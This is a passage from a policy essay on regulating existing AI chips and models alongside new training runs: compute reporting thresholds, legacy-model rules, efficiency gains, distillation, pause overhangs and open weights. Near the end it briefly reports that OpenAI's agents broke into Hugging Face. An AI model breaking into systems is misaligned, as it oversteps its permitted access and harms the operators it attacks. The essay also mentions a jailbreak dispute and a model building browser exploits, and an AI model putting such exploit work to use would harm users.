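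Gathering the world's AI chips into sites watched by a few governments would also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, a company that built superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. That could happen only if those people were able to control it, which Scher and colleagues think is unlikely. Someone who expects neither superintelligence nor a loss of control any time soon has little reason to accept giving a few governments this much power.

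The hardest objection is that governments may refuse to take part or may cheat. Under the proposal, the United States and China could bring in most other countries through trade and security benefits, then use export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, direct disruption against the rest. But by the proposal's own account, neither government is worried enough to agree today. Cheating within the treaty might be harder to stop. If an inventory of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China missed 1%, the missing chips could complete 18 prohibited runs of 10²⁴ FLOP every month. Runs that small may not be dangerous, and the low limit leaves some margin for mistakes. But if those 18,000 chips were in a single hidden data center, they could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 16 days.

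## Reporting thresholds for training runs and the models that came before them

The draft treaty would ban training runs above a fixed size. Enacted laws allow runs of any size but use size to decide which developers must report to a regulator or the public. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 7 million hours for 10²⁵ operations and 70 million for 10²⁶. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $14 million or $140 million, so few small companies will reach either threshold.

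The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

### What starts each duty

In the EU, a developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Developers can give notice early because they allocate computing power to large runs in advance, as the Act's preamble explains in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. A model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, which the developer can contest. If the presumption stands, the developer has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure for as long as it stays on the market.

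In the three American states, the main trigger for reporting is a model's release. Under California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a developer that makes a new frontier model available to outsiders must publish a report with the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model used only internally does not trigger this report, although large developers must send summaries of any assessments of internal use to the state, normally every three months.

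Other duties continue after release. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a theft of model weights that leads to an injury. Large developers must also publish a safety framework covering their frontier models, follow it and review it every year.

New York and Illinois copied most of this, cut the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, and added a filing requirement. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, prohibits large developers from acting to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same clause. Operating a model is a continuing activity, so this is a stock rule that applies equally to models from 2025 and 2027.

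The stock rule requires very little, though. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and need not describe what its models can do unless the regulator asks for more. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the clause covers. Illinois will impose a much stronger continuing duty from 2028, when large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in the United States.

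| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| First event that triggers a duty | Crossing the threshold, or knowing that a model will | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Same as California, plus a filing to develop or operate a model | Same as New York |
| Does the developer's own fine-tuning count? | Yes before release, and probably after | Yes | Yes | Yes |
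| Main duties after release | Risk reduction, incident reports, security | Incident reports, safety framework | Same as California, plus a filing every two years | Same as California, plus a yearly filing and, from 2028, a yearly audit |
| Models released before the law | Must comply by 2 August 2027 | No release report, but other duties apply | No release report, but other duties apply | No release report, but other duties apply |

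### Older models under the state laws

None of the state laws exempts older models, but the most informative requirement, the release report, generally does not apply to them. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, SB 53 requires these reports only for models deployed after the law took effect. A model from 2025 therefore needs a report only if its developer releases a substantially modified version. Large developers write their own criteria for what counts as substantial.

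The laws also apply only where there is a developer to hold responsible. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only host, license or build on other people's models are not frontier developers. The company in the earlier example, which this year starts offering the public an open-weight model from 2024, has no duties under the RAISE Act. Coverage can also depend on verb tense. California and New York cover anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, while the Illinois Senate's text covers anyone who "trains" one. A company that stopped training but kept serving its old models would clearly be a frontier developer in New York and might argue that it isn't one in Illinois.

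The laws don't let a developer excuse a dangerous new model by pointing to an equally dangerous one that anyone can download. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". This prevents developers from justifying each release by pointing to earlier ones, which is the compounding that Bengio and colleagues warn about. The rule makes little sense on a pure marginal-risk view, though, since the new model adds no risk.

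### The EU's transition rules

The AI Act treats old models and old systems differently. Developers who put a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task, like GPT-4) on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Newer models had to comply immediately. The European Commission (2025) says in its guidelines for these developers that it does not expect them to retrain an old model if they can no longer reconstruct what went into it, but they must disclose and justify the gap.

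Two years is a long time for a hosted model to stay in service. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, about two years after its release. A developer that retires an old model before August 2027 never has to bring it into compliance.

High-risk systems are products that use AI for purposes such as hiring, education or biometric identification. Older high-risk systems are exempt indefinitely unless their design changes significantly. In July 2026 the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that kept the deadline for general-purpose models but changed several other dates, as the amended Article 111 in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* shows.

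| What was already on the market | Before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Mark their output as AI-generated by 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until a significant design change |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until a significant design change |
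| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | Same dates | Comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |

The omnibus delayed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, which gives companies that much longer to qualify for the exemption. Qualifying is also easy, because the exemption follows the type and model of the system, as the Council of the EU (2026) explains in the preamble. If a company lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can go on selling identical units without meeting the new requirements.

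The EU exemption is more generous than the one in the 1994 assault weapons ban, which covered only guns that existed before the law. In the EU, one early sale can exempt a product for every later customer, and software costs almost nothing to copy. The rule also gives companies a reason not to improve exempt systems, since redesigning an old hiring tool to make it less biased might end its exemption.

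The Act's outright bans don't have this problem because they don't exempt old systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the omnibus added bans on AI for making sexual deepfakes of people without their consent and for making child sexual abuse material. The bans cover both sale and use, and since 2 December 2026 they have applied no matter when the company first sold the system.

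### An old model beside a new one

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue trained a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and released it in March 2025. Tens of millions of people still use it in March 2027, when the company releases another model. The new model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train but is worse because its training data were poor. Both are available in the EU and in all three states.

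| Duty | Older, stronger model | Newer, weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Release report in the three states | None | Due at release |
| Incident reports in the three states | None (California and Illinois encourage them) | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours elsewhere |
| Safety framework | Need not cover it | Must cover it, in Illinois from 2028 |
| Disclosure statement in New York and Illinois | Not needed for this model | Needed to operate it |
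| EU notification | Part of complying by 2 August 2027 | Within two weeks of knowing that the run will cross 10²⁵ FLOP |
| EU systemic-risk duties | From 2 August 2027 | From release |

Both models are far above the EU's threshold, so the EU treats them alike from August 2027. The three state laws don't cover the older, stronger model, however long people use it, unless its developer's own fine-tuning takes it past 10²⁶ FLOP. These laws add the compute from that fine-tuning to the original total, so the company could cross the threshold by accident. Another 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 6% more, would be enough. A company that wants to avoid the duties can stop short of that.

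If both models were a tenth of the size, neither would cross the American states' thresholds, and only the newer one would cross the EU's. The older one would have only the ordinary duties for general-purpose models, such as documentation, from August 2027. But the European Commission could still add it to the systemic-risk list, on grounds that include its capabilities, access to tools and number of users. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has a wide reach once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Act is the only one of the four laws that can cover a model because many people use it.

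### Reporting clusters as well as runs

Besides training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the 2023 US executive order covered large computing clusters that companies already had. It called for companies to report each cluster's location and computing power. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), the order set the threshold for a cluster at 10²⁰ operations per second.

The order's threshold for clusters was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s in one data center. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster that size would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the order's threshold for training runs, in 29 days. The order would therefore have identified the clusters that could finish a reportable run in about a month, whether or not their owners had announced one. Regulators could have checked that list against the training runs that developers reported. The current laws don't give regulators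 this check, because they rely on developers to identify themselves.

The cluster rule covered almost nothing at first, because hardly anyone had 100,000 H100s in one place in October 2023. xAI's Colossus, which opened in 2024 with about that many, was one of the first such clusters. In September 2024 BIS proposed collecting quarterly reports on runs and clusters, but it never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, just as clusters of that size were becoming more common. The treaty draft also regulates the stock of chips, but its limit of 16 H100s is about 6,000 times lower. Enforcing it would require searches of ordinary buildings, whereas the cluster rule needed only a list of perhaps a few dozen owners.

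### How many models are above the thresholds

Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, so the counts are estimates. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, including 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ FLOP. If the number above 10²⁵ grows at a steady rate from Epoch AI's count to the 2028 forecast, about 50 to 80 models now exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

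The number of models above 10²⁶ is harder to guess. Probably only a few had passed it by mid-2025, including xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. If there were three, the same method gives between 10 and 16 today. This could easily be too low, since the forecast is more than a year old and AI companies have been buying chips rapidly.

On these numbers, few of the models above 10²⁶ came before the state laws, and their share will keep shrinking, so the lack of release reports for them is a fairly small gap. Models below 10²⁶ are a larger one. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-4 are both above the EU threshold but below the American one. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can download, is below both.

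### Is training compute a good filter?

The case for thresholds is mostly that they are easy to apply. A developer knows roughly how large a run will be before starting it, and its size is much easier to check than a claim about what the model can do. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider these points when it does. Caputo, who mostly criticizes thresholds, agrees that they have kept the burden on a few rich companies and off users.

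Reporting thresholds also suit a flow rule, which covers only new training runs. A model trained with more compute than any before it may well be able to do something no available model can, and record-size runs are what raise the danger from published weights above its current level. Older models have had years of public use, so their problems are better known. It therefore makes sense to examine the largest new runs first.

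But a fixed threshold gradually stops picking out the largest runs. Kumar and Manning suggest covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, which they estimate would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Old models would drop out while people were still using them, though. If the largest runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, a record-setting model would leave the covered group after about a year and a half. California may face the same choice, since its yearly review is supposed to keep the definition at the frontier, and raising the threshold would release older models from their remaining duties.

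Critics argue that compute is a poor measure of danger. Ansari cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Caputo thinks regulators came to rely on compute because, for several years, larger runs predictably led to better models. When Caputo wrote in early 2025, several companies' largest runs had reportedly disappointed them, and they were turning to models that reason for longer before answering. If that continued, many more companies could build leading models, and regulators would no longer have a short list of laboratories to watch.

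The state laws partly address this objection by counting reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers and has become an important source of progress. But they don't count inference, so a model can become more capable after training, by thinking for longer or using better tools, without crossing any threshold.

Legislators in New York and California knew they were leaving smaller models out. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from frontier models at a cost of more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended version has no such clause. The amendment also defined large developers by revenue instead of compute, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. In California, legislators removed models below the compute threshold from SB 53, according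 to a California State Assembly analysis. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covers. The final text of SB 53 says that smaller models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

According to Ansari, Pistillo and colleagues defend thresholds as a practical device but want evaluations and monitoring after release alongside them. That position probably fits the evidence best. A threshold is a good way to decide which new models to look at first, but the three state laws also use it to decide which models to ignore for good, and it is a bad way to do that.

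### The bills in Congress

Federal oversight of new models is still voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. Three proposals in Congress would go much further, though none had become law by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

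Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a pure flow rule. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the requirement would not apply to models already on the market. The Act would also give companies a reason to release models before it took effect, just as gun manufacturers rushed out rifles in 1994.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect on deployed models would depend mostly on how far the power to block extends. If that power includes ordering a company to withdraw a model, it could apply to any model the company hosts, however old, but not to copies of published weights on other people's computers.

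The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would probably do the most to regulate existing models. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine models that are already running, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Liability arises when the harm happens, so unless the final text exempts older models, a developer could be liable in 2028 for harm caused by a model from 2024.

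The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. This is an unusually direct flow rule, and it would leave the level already reached unchanged. On the invented danger scale from earlier, a limit of five points a year would let the most dangerous published model rise from 40 to at most 50 in two years, but it would never bring the level below 40. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the recent growth rate of four- to fivefold a year, the largest training runs would be 8 to 11 times larger by then.

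## How existing chips and models become more capable

Even a complete ban on new releases would not hold the level of danger at 40 on the invented scale, because people can get more out of a model after its developer has published it. They can let it work longer on each question, connect it to better tools or train it on a stronger model's outputs. The equation for published models therefore needs another term:

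M(next year) = the larger of M(now) + u and R

Here u is the capability people gain in a year from weights that already exist. If u is 3, the capability level rises from 40 to 43 over the year without any new release. Existing chips also become more capable, since better training methods let the same chips produce a stronger model.

### Better training methods

Developers need less computation each year to train a model to a given ability, because algorithms and training data improve. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), researcher Anson Ho guesses that the requirement falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. This is a personal estimate, not an official Epoch AI figure. At a tenfold rate, the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall within three years to less than 2% of one H100 to keep pace, rather than to about half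 of one.

The usual way to measure how fast the computation needed for a given ability falls is to find the models that reached that ability with the least computation at each date and draw a line through them. These lines are often based on only a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the computation, which taken literally is a 5¹²-fold (244 million-fold) improvement per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its 60-fold figure from one way of weighting such lines. Ho lists the median from the same work as 16-fold. Other estimates are as low as threefold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 had five years earlier and does much better on a test of general knowledge, which suggests a two- to fivefold improvement per year.

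Even at the low end of Ho's range, efficiency gains more than offset wear. If each year the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor a and owners retire a share d of their chips, the number of models with that ability that the remaining chips can train is multiplied by (1 − d) × a. With d = 9%, this number grows 1.8-fold a year at a = 2 and ninefold at a = 10. At a = 2, owners would have to retire half their chips every year to keep it from growing.

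A frozen stock may not get the full benefit, though. Ho thinks much of the measured progress came from better data, and much of the rest from a few inventions that help more in larger runs. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. If that pattern holds, part of the apparent improvement in methods comes from using more chips, and people with few chips miss out on it. But the experiments were tiny, and the paper extrapolates from them across five orders of magnitude.

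### How long a small cluster would need

Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes C = 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and a cluster can perform K FLOP in a three-month run. If the requirement falls by a factor a each year, the cluster can train an equally able model after

years = log(C / K) / log(a)

The table assumes that chips run at 40% of their peak speed, and that a top gaming chip such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 is 40% as fast as an H100.

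| Hardware | K, three-month run | a = 2 | a = 3 | a = 10 | a = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.0 years | 3.2 years | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 16 H100s | 5.0 × 10²² FLOP | 11 years | 6.9 years | 3.3 years | 1.9 years |
| One gaming chip | 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 16 years | 10 years | 4.9 years | 2.9 years |

The bottom row is probably too optimistic. A gaming chip has too little memory to train a large model, and it would benefit least from inventions that work better at scale. The row also assumes tenfold improvement a year for five years, or 100,000 times in total, which is a lot to expect from a trend that nobody can measure well.

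Consumer hardware has caught up much faster than this. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single top gaming chip, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real delay may be somewhat longer because developers of small models tend to tune them for the standard tests. Open-weight models of any size have trailed the best models by about four months this year, according to Epoch AI.

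The delay is short because a company with thousands of chips trains a small model and publishes it, so the owner of the gaming chip doesn't have to train anything. If the large companies stopped publishing, the delay would depend on the biggest cluster whose owner was still willing to publish. At a tenfold rate, it would be about a year and a half if that cluster had 1,000 H100s, and over three years if it had 16. A rule on releases can therefore greatly slow capability gains on consumer hardware, but it has to cover smaller and smaller developers to keep doing so.

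The gains on personal computers have continued since Epoch AI's measurement. The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 gigabytes of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026. Between those dates, the top score among open-weight models that could run on it rose from 10 to 47 on an index of standard tests, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026). The scores come from full versions of the models run in data centers, and the compressed copies that fit on a laptop do slightly worse. One of the new models, Qwen3.6 27B, scores 46 and takes up only 15 gigabytes, so it would also fit on a gaming chip. A laptop bought in 2024 can run all of these models, though a little more slowly than a new one.

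### More computation per question

A user can get better answers from an unchanged model by letting it reason for longer or try many times. If a model finds a working solution in 10% of its attempts, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). Trying many times works best when a computer can check each attempt, as it can for a software attack by testing whether the attack gained access.

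Extra computation of this kind can substitute for training. Ansari gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers immediately but might take only 10²⁴ if it reasons at length and samples repeatedly. The second model's training compute is a hundredth of the American states' thresholds. Models need some training to use extra reasoning time well, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some tests. But once a reasoning model has been published, its users decide how long it thinks.

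In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that the effect on regulation depends on how companies use the extra computation. If they use it to serve customers, publishing weights and keeping them secret both matter less, because a copy is of limited use to somebody who can't afford to run it at full strength. Training thresholds also stop working. If companies instead use the computation inside the lab as part of training new models, the effects are harder to predict.

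For existing stocks, Ord's argument makes chips more important and weights less so. A regulator who can't recall a model's weights can still have some control over the thousands of chips needed to get the most out of them. The later version of the argument, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, October 2025), is more cautious. Ord expects inference scaling at deployment to lower the importance of open-weight models only "somewhat".

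The caution seems justified, because the price of running models is falling so quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculates that the cost of reaching a given test score has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put this at four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing. Some of the drop comes from new chips, which don't help the owner of an old one. They have given about 49% more performance per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI, and dividing that out leaves a fall of nearly ninefold. Companies cutting their profit margins could explain some of the rest. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to remove that effect by using the prices of open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition keeps margins thin. It attributes about a threefold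 fall each year to better methods.

If a task costs $1,000 on a fixed set of chips today, it would cost about $111 after two years if costs fell threefold a year, and about $12 if they fell ninefold. These rates include the switch to newer, smaller models that reach the same score, so costs would fall more slowly without new releases. Still, the cost of inference probably delays the misuse of published weights by a few years at most.

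### Better tools around the same model

A language model on its own only produces text. Agent software turns that text into actions. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. The software can also search the web and keep notes from earlier work. Ansari argues that this can turn a fairly weak model into a powerful agent, whose ability comes as much from the software as from the model.

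There is much less data on techniques that developers apply after the main training than on training itself. The best-known estimate is from Davidson and colleagues in 2023. According to Ho's summary of their rough calculations, a single technique usually improved a model as much as multiplying its training computation by 5 to 30 would have. At the low end, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would perform like one trained with 10²⁶. The gains from different techniques overlap, so multiplying them together would exaggerate the total.

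Agent software is often a separate product from the model, and a new version can work with an old model immediately. Training thresholds and release rules do not cover such an upgrade. There must be a limit to how much tools can help a model that loses track of a long task after a few steps. But nobody knows where that limit is for a given model until people have tried, and they keep trying for years after its release.

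### Distillation

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, passes on part of a strong model's ability at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), also by Ho, about 4 billion tokens of output from DeepSeek's R1 are enough to distill it. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so one pass over 4 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is about one five-thousandth of the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates R1 took, and far below even the 10²² FLOP at which the draft treaty would require approval. Sixteen H100s could finish the pass in a day and a half.

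DeepSeek did this with several sizes of Qwen2.5, an older open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The result depends heavily on the model's size.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
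| Distilled, Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Before distillation, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47% on GPQA in Epoch AI's data. A day and a half of computing on a small cluster would have closed about 60% of the gap to R1, but only because Alibaba had already done the expensive training and published the weights.

Narrow tests make distillation look more effective than it is. Across a broad range of abilities, Ho thinks it reduces the computation needed by several times but probably not ten times, and would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller could keep all its teacher's abilities. Distilled models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. Distillation can spread abilities to other models, but it can't produce one stronger than the best model available to copy. Its savings are probably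 already included in the tenfold estimate for training methods, because researchers usually count only the computation spent on the small model.

Anthropic, which offers its models only as a hosted service, has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens. A developer can stop this by limiting its best model to internal use or selected customers, but it would give up most of the income from that model.

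### The overhang argument

These gains are the basis of a common argument against pausing AI training. If governments stopped all large training runs but left everything else alone, companies would keep buying chips and researchers would keep improving methods. When the pause ended or somebody broke it, developers could use all of this accumulated potential, known as an overhang, at once. A sudden jump could be more dangerous than the same progress in small steps, because nobody would have seen the intermediate models and learned what goes wrong with them.

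The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, according to Epoch AI. The largest possible training run after a two-year pause would therefore be about 2.5 times bigger than today's. The effective increase would be 250-fold if methods improved tenfold a year during the pause, and 10-fold if they improved twofold a year.

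So the argument depends mostly on whether methods keep improving during a pause, and there is good reason to doubt that they would improve as fast. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, and many ideas that work in small runs fail in large ones. Without large runs, researchers would have trouble telling which ideas work at scale. If much of the measured progress comes from scaling up a few inventions, as Ho suspects, a pause on scaling would completely stop that part of the progress. Improvements in data might continue, since they depend less on the size of the run.

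A pause could also slow chip purchases, because companies buy chips partly to train bigger models. But Sastry and colleagues estimate that inference already takes up most AI computing, and customers would still want to use existing models, so purchases would probably slow but not stop.

Supporters of a pause also say it would give researchers time to learn how to control existing models, and governments time to build the inspection systems they lack today. The value of that time depends on whether safety research can make progress without newer models to study, which researchers disagree about.

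The overhang results from pausing the flow of new training runs while the stocks of chips and methods keep growing. Governments could reduce it by also limiting chips, or by lifting the pause in stages so that each year's largest run is only a few times bigger than the last. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would go furthest, monitoring chips and restricting both training and research on methods. Someone who accepts the overhang argument can therefore either oppose a pause or argue that it must cover stocks too.

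### Rules on running models

If models become more capable through how people use them, a regulator could impose duties on whoever runs them. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 2026) is the most systematic attempt to assess which duties would be practical. It rates 20 measures for monitoring what models are used for, verifying claims about them and enforcing limits. The best rating, "currently deployable", means a major provider already uses the underlying technology. The other ratings are for measures that need two to three more years, measures that need five to ten, and measures that exist only in academic papers.

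Fifteen of the 20 measures rely on technology that providers already use. Researchers first suggested identity checks and record-keeping for companies that rent large training clusters, and one proposal would extend them to customers who only run models. Applying them to these customers is harder because a provider handles huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by other programs. A second rater checked seven of the 20 ratings and agreed on five. The second rater considered one measure, reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, further from ready than the first rater did.

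The ratings cover the technology, not how well a measure would resist someone trying to defeat it. The measures work when the provider cooperates and the user has low or medium skill, but Ansari found none adequate against a government determined to get around them. Controls on the hosting platform can survive fine-tuning, but trained-in refusals do not. The ratings are based on large commercial providers, so they are of little use for judging a model run on a laptop.

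These would mostly be stock rules, since they apply to any model a company runs, whatever its age. They would suit the chips that big cloud companies own, which make up most of the stock. They would intrude more on privacy than rules on training runs, because checking how people use a model can involve reading their questions, while checking a training run involves one company's computers.

### Defenses improve too

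An old model's danger also depends on the defenses against it. Aarne and Petrie expect these defenses to improve as defenders get stronger models. If they improve by more than u each year, an old model becomes less dangerous even as it grows more capable.

There is a little evidence that defenses are holding. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Three months is a short time, and a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies.

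Bogaart and colleagues describe a less reassuring test, in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser at a cost of about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws by studying security fixes that defenders had already written but that had not yet reached users.

Installed software is also a stock, and a fix protects only the copies that people update. Browser defenders can protect users sooner by sending out updates faster. Defenses in biology, such as developing a vaccine and giving it to millions of people, take much longer. An old model that is good at biology could therefore stay dangerous for years after one that is good at hacking has become harmless.

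## Open weights: releases that cannot be recalled

A government that decides a model is dangerous can sometimes have it switched off. The US government did this to two models in June 2026. The next day, a Chinese company released a third model with open weights, so nobody could switch it off.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), so it disabled both models worldwide. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026), the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model.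 The department later reversed the order, and access returned on 1 July.

On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, published the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy, change and sell them. Graylin and Rosenwasser see the release as a response to the order, but a model can't be built overnight, so the order can have affected only the release date and the marketing.

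Suppose Beijing had told Z.ai a week later to withdraw GLM-5.2. Z.ai could have closed its download page and asked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, to delete its copy, but copies people had already downloaded would have kept working without any contact with Z.ai. If 10,000 people had downloaded the model and each independently had a 99.9% chance of deleting it on request, about ten copies would have survived on average. The chance of none surviving would have been about 0.005% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), and one copy is enough to supply everybody again.

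A recall can also be a mistake. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the method amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government backed down within three weeks. Customers who run a downloaded model don't face this risk. Palantir, a US defense contractor, advised its customers to use open weights for that reason, so the permanence that worries regulators is also a selling point.

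### Export law on weights

Z.ai did not need American permission to publish its own model. An American company would not have needed it either, because US export rules exclude technology and software that anyone can freely obtain.

The only general export control the United States has placed on model weights also exempted published weights. BIS created it in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, under the export control code ECCN 4E091, to cover the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In principle, a developer who needed a license to send a model to one foreign customer could have avoided the requirement by publishing the weights for anyone to download. BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, since controlling them would achieve little.

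The control never had any effect. BIS told its officials on 13 May 2025 not to enforce it, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, and BIS formally removed it with the rest of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department therefore had no working rule on weights, and acted by sending a letter to one company. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The legal basis looks weak. Users of a hosted model never receive its weights. BIS decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network is not an export, and it is hard to see why selling a model's answers would be one. The government could reply that some answers contain controlled technology, but its order covered all of them.

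Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. These have to come before publication and probably include the chips that developers train on. After publication, governments can only try to influence the people who host or use the model.

### The marginal-risk argument

People who oppose restrictions on open weights often say that one more release changes little. The argument has four premises:

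1. People can already download a model about as capable as the new one.
2. Anyone who wants to misuse the new model could use the old one about as easily.
3. The harm depends on what people can do, not on how many different models let them do it.
4. Nobody can take the old model back.

If all four are true, blocking the release gives up its benefits and prevents almost no harm. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, applies the same reasoning to restrictions on any single provider. Such restrictions may control a capability, or may only determine who can get it easily and who has to look elsewhere.

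The benefits of open weights can include security. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 as part of its defense, according to *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026).

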